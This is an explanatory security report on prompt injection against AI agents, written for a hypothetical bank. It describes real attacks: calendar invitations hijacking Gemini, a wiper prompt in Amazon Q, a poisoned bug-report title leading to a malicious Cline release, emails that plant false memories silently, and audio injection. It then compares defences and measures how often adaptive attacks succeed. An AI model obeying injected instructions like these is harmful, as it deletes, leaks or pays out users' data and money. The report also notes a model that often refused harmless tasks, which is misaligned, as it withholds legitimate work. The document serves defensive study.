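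Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hijacked Google's Gemini assistant by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and then, depending on the invitation, opened the user's apartment windows, turned on the boiler or the lights, deleted a random event or read out abuse. On an Android phone, it could also start a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes.

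Google had tried to prevent one part of Gemini from misusing another. A central model hands tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices, and only the central model can start an agent. But the calendar agent has to report what it finds, and its report included the invitation's title. The instruction planted there was to wait until the user said something like "thanks". The central model then started the home agent itself, which the rules allowed.

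The researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, and Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a live product. The attacks depended on the victim's settings, since some calendars add invitations only from known senders or after the user accepts.

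Nassi and colleagues rate an action's operational impact by how hard it is to undo. Turning on a light is minor, while losing control of an account is critical. Opening a window is also minor by this measure, but they rate its safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in before anyone closes it.

The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks score (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, or "very likely". They score this high because an attacker needs only a laptop, moderate skill, the victim's email address and less than a day, and the victim only has to ask an everyday question. The rating measures how easy an attack is, so the study's finding that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk doesn't mean that such attacks are common.

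### Ranking the powers of Larkfield's assistant

Larkfield can rank its assistant's powers in a similar way. It should list them from the assistant's tools and login, because the system prompt describes only what the assistant is supposed to do. Suppose the bank now has the assistant make routine account changes as well as answer mail.

| Power | How the bank undoes it | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
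| Draft a reply | Delete the draft | None, unless an employee has sent it |
| Add a case note | Delete the note | Staff may have acted on it |
| Block a card | Unblock it | The customer may have been unable to pay for a hotel |
| Change a phone number | Restore the old number | A thief may have received login codes on the new one |
| Delete correspondence | Restore a backup, if the assistant's login can't delete that too | Anything newer than the backup |
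| Send an email | Send a correction | The customer may have followed false payment instructions |
| Pay a refund to a new account | Ask the receiving bank to return it | The money may be gone |

The harm also depends on how many times the assistant can act. An employee might unblock one card in three minutes, but if the assistant blocked all 400,000 customers' cards overnight, unblocking them one at a time would take 20,000 hours. Larkfield should record how many times the assistant can use each power before someone notices.

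Some powers are also more dangerous together, such as changing a phone number and requesting a password reset. Some damage is hard to find because nothing visible happens. If a hijacked assistant marks an unanswered complaint as resolved, the customer keeps waiting and the employee has no reason to look at the case again.

### The deletion order in Amazon's coding assistant

An attacker can also plant an instruction in the agent's own software. In July 2025, somebody did this to the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's AI assistant to a code editor. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the attacker's prompt was an instruction to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts as part of a supposed clean-up.

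*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that an automated build process had an access token with excessive permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS shipped the code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS says it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS withdrew the version and told customers to update.

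SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that the extension has been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total doesn't show how many people received the tampered version. The malicious code didn't harm customers because it contained a mistake. Larkfield should keep backups that its agents' logins can't delete, since a similar instruction to delete data could arrive in a routine update from a trusted supplier.

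A few months later, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged a different weakness in the same product: if a user's chat session opened a malicious file, some commands could run without human confirmation, and invisible characters could disguise them. The commands included "find" and "echo", which people normally use to search for files and display text. When Larkfield lists its agents' powers, it should consider everything a command can do, including uses its name doesn't suggest.

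### An attack that reached Cline's users

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, a popular AI coding tool, put unwanted software on users' computers. It began with the agent that Cline used to sort bug reports.

1. Somebody filed a public bug report with an injected instruction in its title, which *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) identifies as the way in.
2. The sorting agent, which ran on Claude, read the title. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent, and that it could run commands and edit files.
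3. The attacker tampered with a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, and obtained credentials for publishing Cline, according to the AI Incident Database.
4. On 17 February, the attacker used a publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without users' consent.

The release was available for about eight hours before Cline withdrew it and revoked the token. The company described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that the attack had exposed users' data, so the confirmed harm is the unwanted installation. An attacker with the same access could have distributed much more harmful software. The security researcher Adnan Khan had published the flaw eight days earlier, after getting no response to his private report.

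The agent that sorted bug reports could run commands, and the cache gave an attacker a path from it to the system that published software for every user. A company ranking its agents by their job descriptions would probably have put this one near the bottom, because sorting bug reports sounds harmless. Larkfield should therefore also list the systems that use its assistant's output. For example, a note the assistant writes might start an automatic refund.

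### Four findings in ten days

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks or weaknesses involving AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that they share one flaw, but only one relied on planted text, an email that altered an agent's memory.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in a user's browser. The company Manifold Security found that another extension could imitate a user's click and start any of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail and calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it ran immediately.

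TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* says Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day. The Hacker News examined the then-current version and found the flaw still there, with no patch as of 14 July. The attack was a demonstration, and an attacker would first need an extension with access to Claude's website in the victim's browser. Training the model to resist injected text wouldn't help, because the task is genuine and the software treats it as started by the user.

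Another team poisoned a freely downloadable model, and the fourth surveyed connectors, the software that links agents to outside services, and how they change. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, describes an earlier demonstration of the danger of such changes. In April 2025, Invariant Labs built a connector that offered random facts, then changed the description that the agent read. The new description made the agent misuse a WhatsApp connector the user had already approved and send the user's message history to a stranger. Larkfield should review a connector again whenever its description changes.

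Weeks later, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity hijacked five AI browsers with ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations, Notebookcheck reports. One invitation led Perplexity's Comet to compromise the user's password manager, according to CTech. Zenity sells protection for agents and had just announced $125 million in new funding, so it had a commercial interest in dramatic results. But access to a password manager should still come first in any list of what an agent can do, since it may open all the user's other accounts.

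### Instructions that outlast the conversation

Closing a conversation empties the context window, but many agents also keep a memory, which may be a set of text files or a database. The agent's software copies parts of this memory into the context window for each new task. If an injected instruction gets the agent to save a false fact or preference, the saved entry can affect a conversation weeks later, when the email that carried the instruction is no longer in the context window.

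Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could make an agent save a false memory without mentioning it to the user, then act on it in a later session. The attacker couldn't see the agent's replies or try again, so the researchers trained a model to write the emails, letting it practise on a similar agent of their own. They then tested it on 56 new cases.

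When the agent checked email on a schedule, the whole attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked it to check email, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simpler, handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model, so a bank that tests its assistant only with well-known tricks could wrongly conclude it is safe. The researchers used a language model to judge success, which may have introduced some errors.

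When the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, complete success fell to between 1.8% and 23.2%, depending on the agent and model, mostly because the replies revealed the change. But the agent still saved the false memory in 34–95% of cases, and an employee who reads about it in a report has to remove it.

An attacker can get a similar effect with an instruction file. Programmers put standing instructions for a coding agent in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent loads when it starts work in that folder. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the file told the agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's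 tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) covers both this attempt and a tampered Claude Code extension that was available for about 11 hours in a marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor. The extension was conventional malicious software, so it doesn't belong in a count of prompt injections.

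### Finding and clearing a false memory

The clearest sign of an attack in a log is a change to memory during a task that didn't call for one, such as summarising the morning's mail. Larkfield's software should record the old and new text of every memory entry, the employee's request and the outside material in the context window at the time. Zhang and colleagues tried a program that compares an agent's full activity with the user's request, and it missed 93% of the attacks on one agent and 40% on another, so automatic review is not enough.

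The logs also have to go back far enough. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and uses it in unrelated tasks weeks later. If Larkfield deletes its logs after 30 days and the agent acts on the stored text after 40, investigators will see the harmful action but not its cause.

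The order of the clean-up matters, because an agent that is still running may read the same email and save the false memory again.

1. Stop the assistant's scheduled tasks, suspend its login, and copy its memory and logs for the investigation.
2. Remove the email, page or invitation from everything the assistant can search.
3. Delete the false entry, or restore the memory from a copy made before the attack. Search for the same claim in summaries, instruction files and scheduled tasks.
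4. Check every action the assistant has taken since the entry appeared, and reverse the harmful ones where possible.
5. Start a new conversation and ask something that the false memory would have affected.

Some attacks can recur without using the agent's memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the Gemini invitation could take effect again whenever the user asked about calendar events, although this wasn't certain. To prevent this, the user has to delete the invitation.

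### Instructions in sound

Models that accept audio can also receive injected instructions through it. Researchers attacked older voice assistants this way in 2016, with speech too distorted for people to understand, and in 2017, with ultrasound. Those assistants could carry out only a limited set of commands, while an agent may combine several tools to follow an instruction its developer never anticipated.

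The simplest attack uses ordinary speech. If Larkfield transcribes voicemail and adds the text to customers' cases, a caller can dictate an instruction that reaches the assistant even though its model accepts only text. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the words if no employee hears them, either because nobody plays the recording or because an automated agent answers the call.

Disguised sound is more useful to an attacker when people can hear it too, as in a meeting where an assistant takes notes. The attacker can make small changes to a recording, calculate how each one affects the model's output, and keep those that bring the output closer to the desired response. This is easier with access to the model's weights, and anyone can download the original version of Larkfield's model.

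A traditional phone line carries frequencies only up to about 3,400 hertz, so it removes ultrasound. Its compression may also spoil subtle changes to a recording, as can echo and background noise in a room. But an attacker can allow for these distortions when preparing the recording, and clear speech needs no such preparation because phones are built to carry it. Larkfield should test a telephone agent with plainly spoken instructions first, then with altered recordings, over the same kinds of lines its customers use.

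## Choosing defences against prompt injection

Programmers have largely learned to prevent SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name. The attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a vulnerable program pastes it into the command it sends to the database. To prevent this, programmers use a parameterised query, in which they write the command with gaps and send the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites ran on databases without this protection, and is now rare.

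David C warns that the comparison leads security staff to expect an equally complete fix for language models. Language models don't keep commands apart from data, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

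The companies that build these models don't promise a complete defence. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in OpenAI's web browser, compares it to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI expects training and other safeguards to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, since banks already employ people whom fraudsters can deceive. But a fraudster has to deceive employees one at a time, while an email that hijacks one company's assistant may work on many other assistants that use the same model.

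*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be fully prevented in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of vectors without enforcing a separation between them. These models can't reliably tell where each piece of text came from, and outside text helps determine what they do next. A finite set of training examples also can't guarantee the right response to every possible rewording of an attack.

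The proof doesn't rule out an acceptably low failure rate. It also doesn't apply to models with separate channels for instructions and data, which the paper recommends developing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists options such as blocks of input that a model can read but can't follow as instructions. These are research directions, so Larkfield can't buy them yet.

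Newer models offer some evidence that training can help defend against prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attacks on several models. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't show immunity, because adaptive attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

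*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough, because false data can also do harm. If an email gives a thief's account number for a refund, the assistant could ignore every instruction in the email and still pay the thief.

### Training, marking and filtering

Developers train the model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, the user next and outside text last. They fine-tune it on examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked text. OpenAI also trains a second model to attack its agent. The attacking model writes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the injection several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work. One of them was an email that made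 the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

Larkfield benefits from such training when it downloads a model, but the bank's own fine-tuning could weaken the protection, so it should test the model again afterwards. Training can also make a model too cautious. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

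Marking takes fewer resources. The software puts tags around an email, or encodes its text, to indicate that it is data. Another version repeats the employee's request after the email, so that it is the last instruction the model reads. Neither guarantees that the model will treat the email as data. For example, an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the email and continue as if the outside text had ended.

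Filters are meant to remove the attack before the model reads it. A detector classifies each text as safe or hostile, while a sanitiser, usually another LLM, rewrites the text without the suspicious parts. A filter can also screen each request the agent sends to a tool, removing private data that the task doesn't need.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these defences on AgentDojo, a widely used test in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, email and chat. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

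| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 58% |
| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 28% |
| Marking outside text | 72% | 42% |
| Detector | 41% | 8% |
| Removing private data from tool requests | 70% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 74% | 0% |

Repeating the request halved the number of successful attacks without making the agent less useful, so Larkfield may as well do it. The detector stopped many more attacks, but with it the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks.

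The sanitiser's perfect score needs more caution because Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed the sanitiser themselves, and they conclude that the attacks in such tests are too weak. On another test, 16% of attacks still succeeded, which they attribute to attacks that looked harmless. A sanitiser is also a language model that reads the attacker's words, so the attacker can try to deceive it too.

David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) objects to every filter that works by probability, arguing that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 different emails has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

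### How CaMeL keeps outside text away from decisions

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models, one with tools and one without, and letting only the one without tools read outside text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system and fixes a flaw in it.

Suppose a Larkfield employee opens an email and tells the assistant to send the customer the statement they want.

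1. The trusted model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to open the email, find the account number, month and reply address in it, fetch the statement and send it.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line. To find the details in the email, it calls the second model, which must answer in a fixed form, such as eight digits, a month and an address.
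3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value inherits the labels of whatever it was made from, so the reply address counts as outside text.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the bank's rules. One rule might allow a statement to go only to the account holder's registered address. If the email gives a different one, the interpreter refuses or asks the employee.

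An instruction in the email to send fifty other statements cannot change the program, because the trusted model wrote the program without reading the email. The labels protect against the false reply address, which Willison's original design would have missed. In that design, the second model could extract a thief's address from the email, and the first model would send the statement there while still following its plan.

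The division also helps with privacy. Larkfield could rent a powerful model to write the programs and run a smaller one on its own computers to read the mail, so the outside supplier would never see a customer's letter.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers reported that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, according to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but the agent completed only 54% of ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The paper promotes a rival system, which completed 59, and its researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may explain part of the difference from the 54% figure.

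CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks, where it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the failures they examined happened because the trusted model has to finish its program before any of the data has been read. An ordinary agent can read an email, discover that it needs another record and look it up, but CaMeL can take only the steps already in its program. It is therefore poorly suited to a request like "Deal with the morning's mail", where the emails determine what needs doing. Larkfield could have the program sort each email into one of ten types and follow a fixed procedure for each, but then the sender can influence which procedure runs. For example, somebody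 might get a stranger's card blocked by writing a convincing report of its loss.

The bank also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also estimate that having the second model read ten emails could add more than ten seconds. Both work for a security start-up, and their time estimate is based on GPT-4's speed, but CaMeL's developers also acknowledge that maintaining the rules is a burden.

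### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Companies increasingly use several agents that pass work to one another, and protecting each one separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to message a coworker on Slack with a summary of job applicants. It worked with two other agents, one that read the applicants' database and one that sent messages. CaMeL protected each of the three agents. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator passed it on when it put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's trusted model treated the instruction as part of the request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

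Multi-CaMeL splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a sealed package of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's trusted model never reads the package's contents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The software still has one weakness, which is that the interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it.

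Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because a program written in advance has to allow for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the trusted model write programs with many alternative branches, averaging 213 lines compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five programs worked. With a single program, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks that the unprotected one had completed, or 28%.

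Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can choose which of the program's branches the agent follows, an attack they call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Neither checking the screen against the page's code nor asking another model to confirm what was there reliably prevented the attack.

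Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the program before any of it runs. Their software turns it into a map of possible steps and examines every path for violations of rules such as this one:

Always (the program pays a refund ⇒ the account number did not come from outside text)

If a path breaks the rule, the trusted model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. Larkfield would then find a forbidden refund before the assistant had sent half its letters. The software assumes a loop might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

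### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's August 2026 guidance is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary despite these defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. OWASP thinks few incidents are on record partly because security teams already work hard to prevent such attacks.

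David C cites a rule for setting those limits from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. Anyone can forge the sender's name on an email, so an assistant reading Larkfield's mail should have a stranger's permissions, which might let it read the public fee schedule. If a customer writes through the bank's app after signing in, the software can give the assistant a login that gives access only to that customer's account and expires when the task ends.

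OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends similarly narrow, short-lived logins, and advises companies to enforce each limit close to the action it controls. Larkfield should therefore set its refund limit in the payment system, because the model may not follow a limit written in the system prompt. OpenAI also suggests working out the worst action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. If the assistant can pay 1,000 refunds a day of up to £50 each without approval, it could pay out £50,000 a day.

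Another option is to select the tools the assistant can use based on the employee's request, before it reads any outside text, and lock the rest. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 58% to 7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83% to 73%. It doesn't help when an attack needs only the tools that the task requires. For example, an assistant that needs outgoing mail to answer a customer can also use it to send private data to an attacker.

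Ariel Fogel described less obvious ways that permissions can fail in a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Some attacks were easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on a list of approved commands. In other cases, the agent's output changed the limits of the closed environment that was supposed to contain it. Larkfield's assistant should have no way to edit its own permissions. The bank should also investigate refused tool requests, because David C expects attackers to need several attempts to succeed.

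### Applying the Rule of Two at Larkfield

Meta's Rule of Two is a design test based on these limits. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as blocking a card.

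Larkfield's assistant has all three properties, so the bank has to remove one or involve a person.

| What the bank removes | What the assistant can still do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outside | Look up accounts, send letters and change records for employees | Read every email and type in what the customer wants |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Answer general questions about fees and opening hours | Handle every email about a particular account |
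| Sending messages and making changes | Read emails, look up accounts and draft replies | Check and send every reply, and make every refund, card block or change of details |

The bank can use different arrangements for different emails. Suppose it receives 1,000 emails a day, and 300 ask general questions. An assistant without access to accounts can answer those by itself. For the other 700, a second assistant can draft replies for employees to check. If each check takes one minute, that adds up to about 12 hours of staff time a day, compared with 58 hours if employees spent five minutes writing each reply. An attacker might trick the sorting software into sending an email to the wrong assistant, but neither assistant can both access private data and send messages.

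To remove a property, the bank also has to deal with the entries on its lists that are easy to miss, such as web images in the second assistant's drafts and case notes that quote an email.

Meta would allow an agent to send messages without approval to trusted recipients. For Larkfield, a registered address isn't enough to make a customer a trusted recipient, because a thief can open an account. The thief could then email an instruction to fetch somebody else's records, and the assistant would send them to the thief's registered address. Automatic replies are safe from this attack only if the software limits the assistant to the account of the customer it is answering.

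An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent could search the web and then open private records, provided the software turns off all outside communication before the agent opens them and keeps it off.

Fogel calls the Rule of Two a helpful heuristic but says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. Meta doesn't present it as complete protection either. An injected email could still make the second assistant write in its draft that the customer has passed an identity check, and an employee might believe it.

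### When people approve by habit

Several of these defences end by asking an employee for permission, which works only if the employee reads the request. If Larkfield's staff check 700 drafts a day and one email a month contains a successful injection, they will see about 14,000 harmless drafts for each dangerous one. CaMeL's developers warn that repeated requests can cause fatigue, and Meta says its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

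Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the risk. The assistant could read open information without asking, get a quick confirmation for changes inside the user's own workspace, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside. But they put all outgoing email in the strictest group, which at Larkfield would include most of the day's work. The bank would do better to let software handle what a fixed rule can decide, such as whether a reply goes to the right customer, and have employees review only new payees, changed phone numbers and unusual refunds.

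The approval request also has to show what will happen. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the record it concerns and the destination. Larkfield's software should take these details from the tool request itself, because a hijacked assistant could describe a payment to a thief as a routine refund. The employee should see "Pay £2,400 to an account first used today", with the account number and the email that led to the request.

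Larkfield can check whether its staff still read these requests by occasionally adding a fake one, such as a refund to an account in the wrong name, and counting how many employees approve it. The software should discard approved fakes so that no money is paid out.

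## Measuring how often injected instructions succeed

Suppliers will quote percentages to Larkfield, for example that a model resists 97% of injections or that a filter stops 99%. These figures can differ greatly for the same product, depending on which tasks the testers chose, what the attacker knew and how many attempts the attacker had. A good figure is also of little use if the assistant no longer does its job.

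### How AgentDojo keeps score

AgentDojo, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues used to compare defences, is the test behind many published figures on injection. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built four simulated workplaces, each with ordinary tasks for the agent, such as paying a bill, and goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The test pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The simulated bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs. The first version of the test had 629 pairs across all four workplaces, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at over 900.

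The injected text is placed where an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated workplace, for example whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The measured success rate can also depend on the judge. In *INFUSE* (2026), it was 19.6% when a language model judged the attacks and 15.4% under a fixed rule.

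AgentDojo reports three figures:

- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the attack success rate, here the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met
- the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

A buyer needs all three, because an agent can have an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything or by being too incompetent to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

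### One attempt or a hundred

As with a voice check, repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each injection has an independent 1% chance of success, a supplier could truthfully describe the product as 99% resistant, but the chance that at least one of 100 injections succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower. The attack may always work on some tasks and never on others, as with some customers' voices, so repeating it gains little. But an attacker who can see why an attempt failed will do better next time. Many attempts also rely on the same trick, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyzes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition. In one, a fake approval from a vice-president fooled an expenses agent, and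 essentially the same trick made a supply agent multiply an order by 50.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave an automated attacker up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo scenario. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, it succeeded in 75% of them. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the median successful attack would have taken about 270 attempts, but the actual median was 58. The attacker succeeded early in the vulnerable scenarios, and hundreds of further attempts on the others achieved little. Larkfield should therefore ask suppliers for the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts.

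It should also ask what the percentage is a share of. The same researchers held a contest for handwritten injections. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions got past GPT-5 Mini protected by a simple defence, yet the contestants beat every challenge. A supplier could therefore report a rate of 0.2% or 100%, depending on whether it counts submissions or challenges.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

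Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences were meant to stop injections and two to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In the automated version for AgentDojo, one language model writes an injection, the agent reads it, and another model scores how close it came to succeeding. The first model then revises the more promising attempts. The table shows results for seven of the defences on an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard message that comes with AgentDojo.

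| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Marking outside text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
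| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%. The attackers got past StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case they tried, and the two jailbreak defences failed 98% and 100% of the time.

A buyer could learn almost nothing from a score of zero against fixed attacks. MELON and PIGuard both scored zero, but so did GPT-5 Mini without any defence. Repeating the user's request halved the number of successful attacks in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, but it barely hindered an attacker who adapted. Larkfield can keep using this defence against careless attackers, but it doesn't justify giving the assistant more access.

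The attackers saw what the agent did after each attempt and, when a detector was in place, the detector's confidence. A stranger emailing Larkfield might see only a reply, or nothing. But the bank shouldn't rely on this difference, because anyone can practice on the public version of its model.

The study also has gaps that matter to a bank. The researchers used 80 scenarios and left out AgentDojo's banking ones, which they considered less realistic. They didn't test CaMeL and similar designs, which would have automatically stopped most of the attacks. The percentages also can't be used to rank all 12 defences, because the researchers didn't run the same tests on each one.

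People were better attackers than the automated search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants collectively succeeded in all and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds took part while the search ran only once per scenario. But the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so a defence that passes an automated test may still fail against a patient person.

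### When a bigger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers such as OpenAI also train their models on the injections that automated attackers find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best-protected agent. The researchers ran two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks, then retrained the model separately on the attacks each tool found.

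| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken into | 69% | 33% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The last row gives the worst result from three kinds of attack that weren't used in training. The researchers chose these 40 AgentDojo tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected model, so 47.5% would be too high an estimate for ordinary tasks.

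The two tools differ by only eight tasks, and some of that difference could be chance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another training method and another model, and PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Outside the main comparison, though, the gaps were only one or two tasks. The study gives good reason to doubt that more attacks mean better protection, but much weaker evidence that they make protection worse.

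He and his colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer can satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers sorted the attacks by technique, they found that new techniques soon stopped appearing in either collection. However, a language model did the grading, and nobody checked its grades against human judgement. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors who advertise thousands of successful test attacks how many were the same attack.

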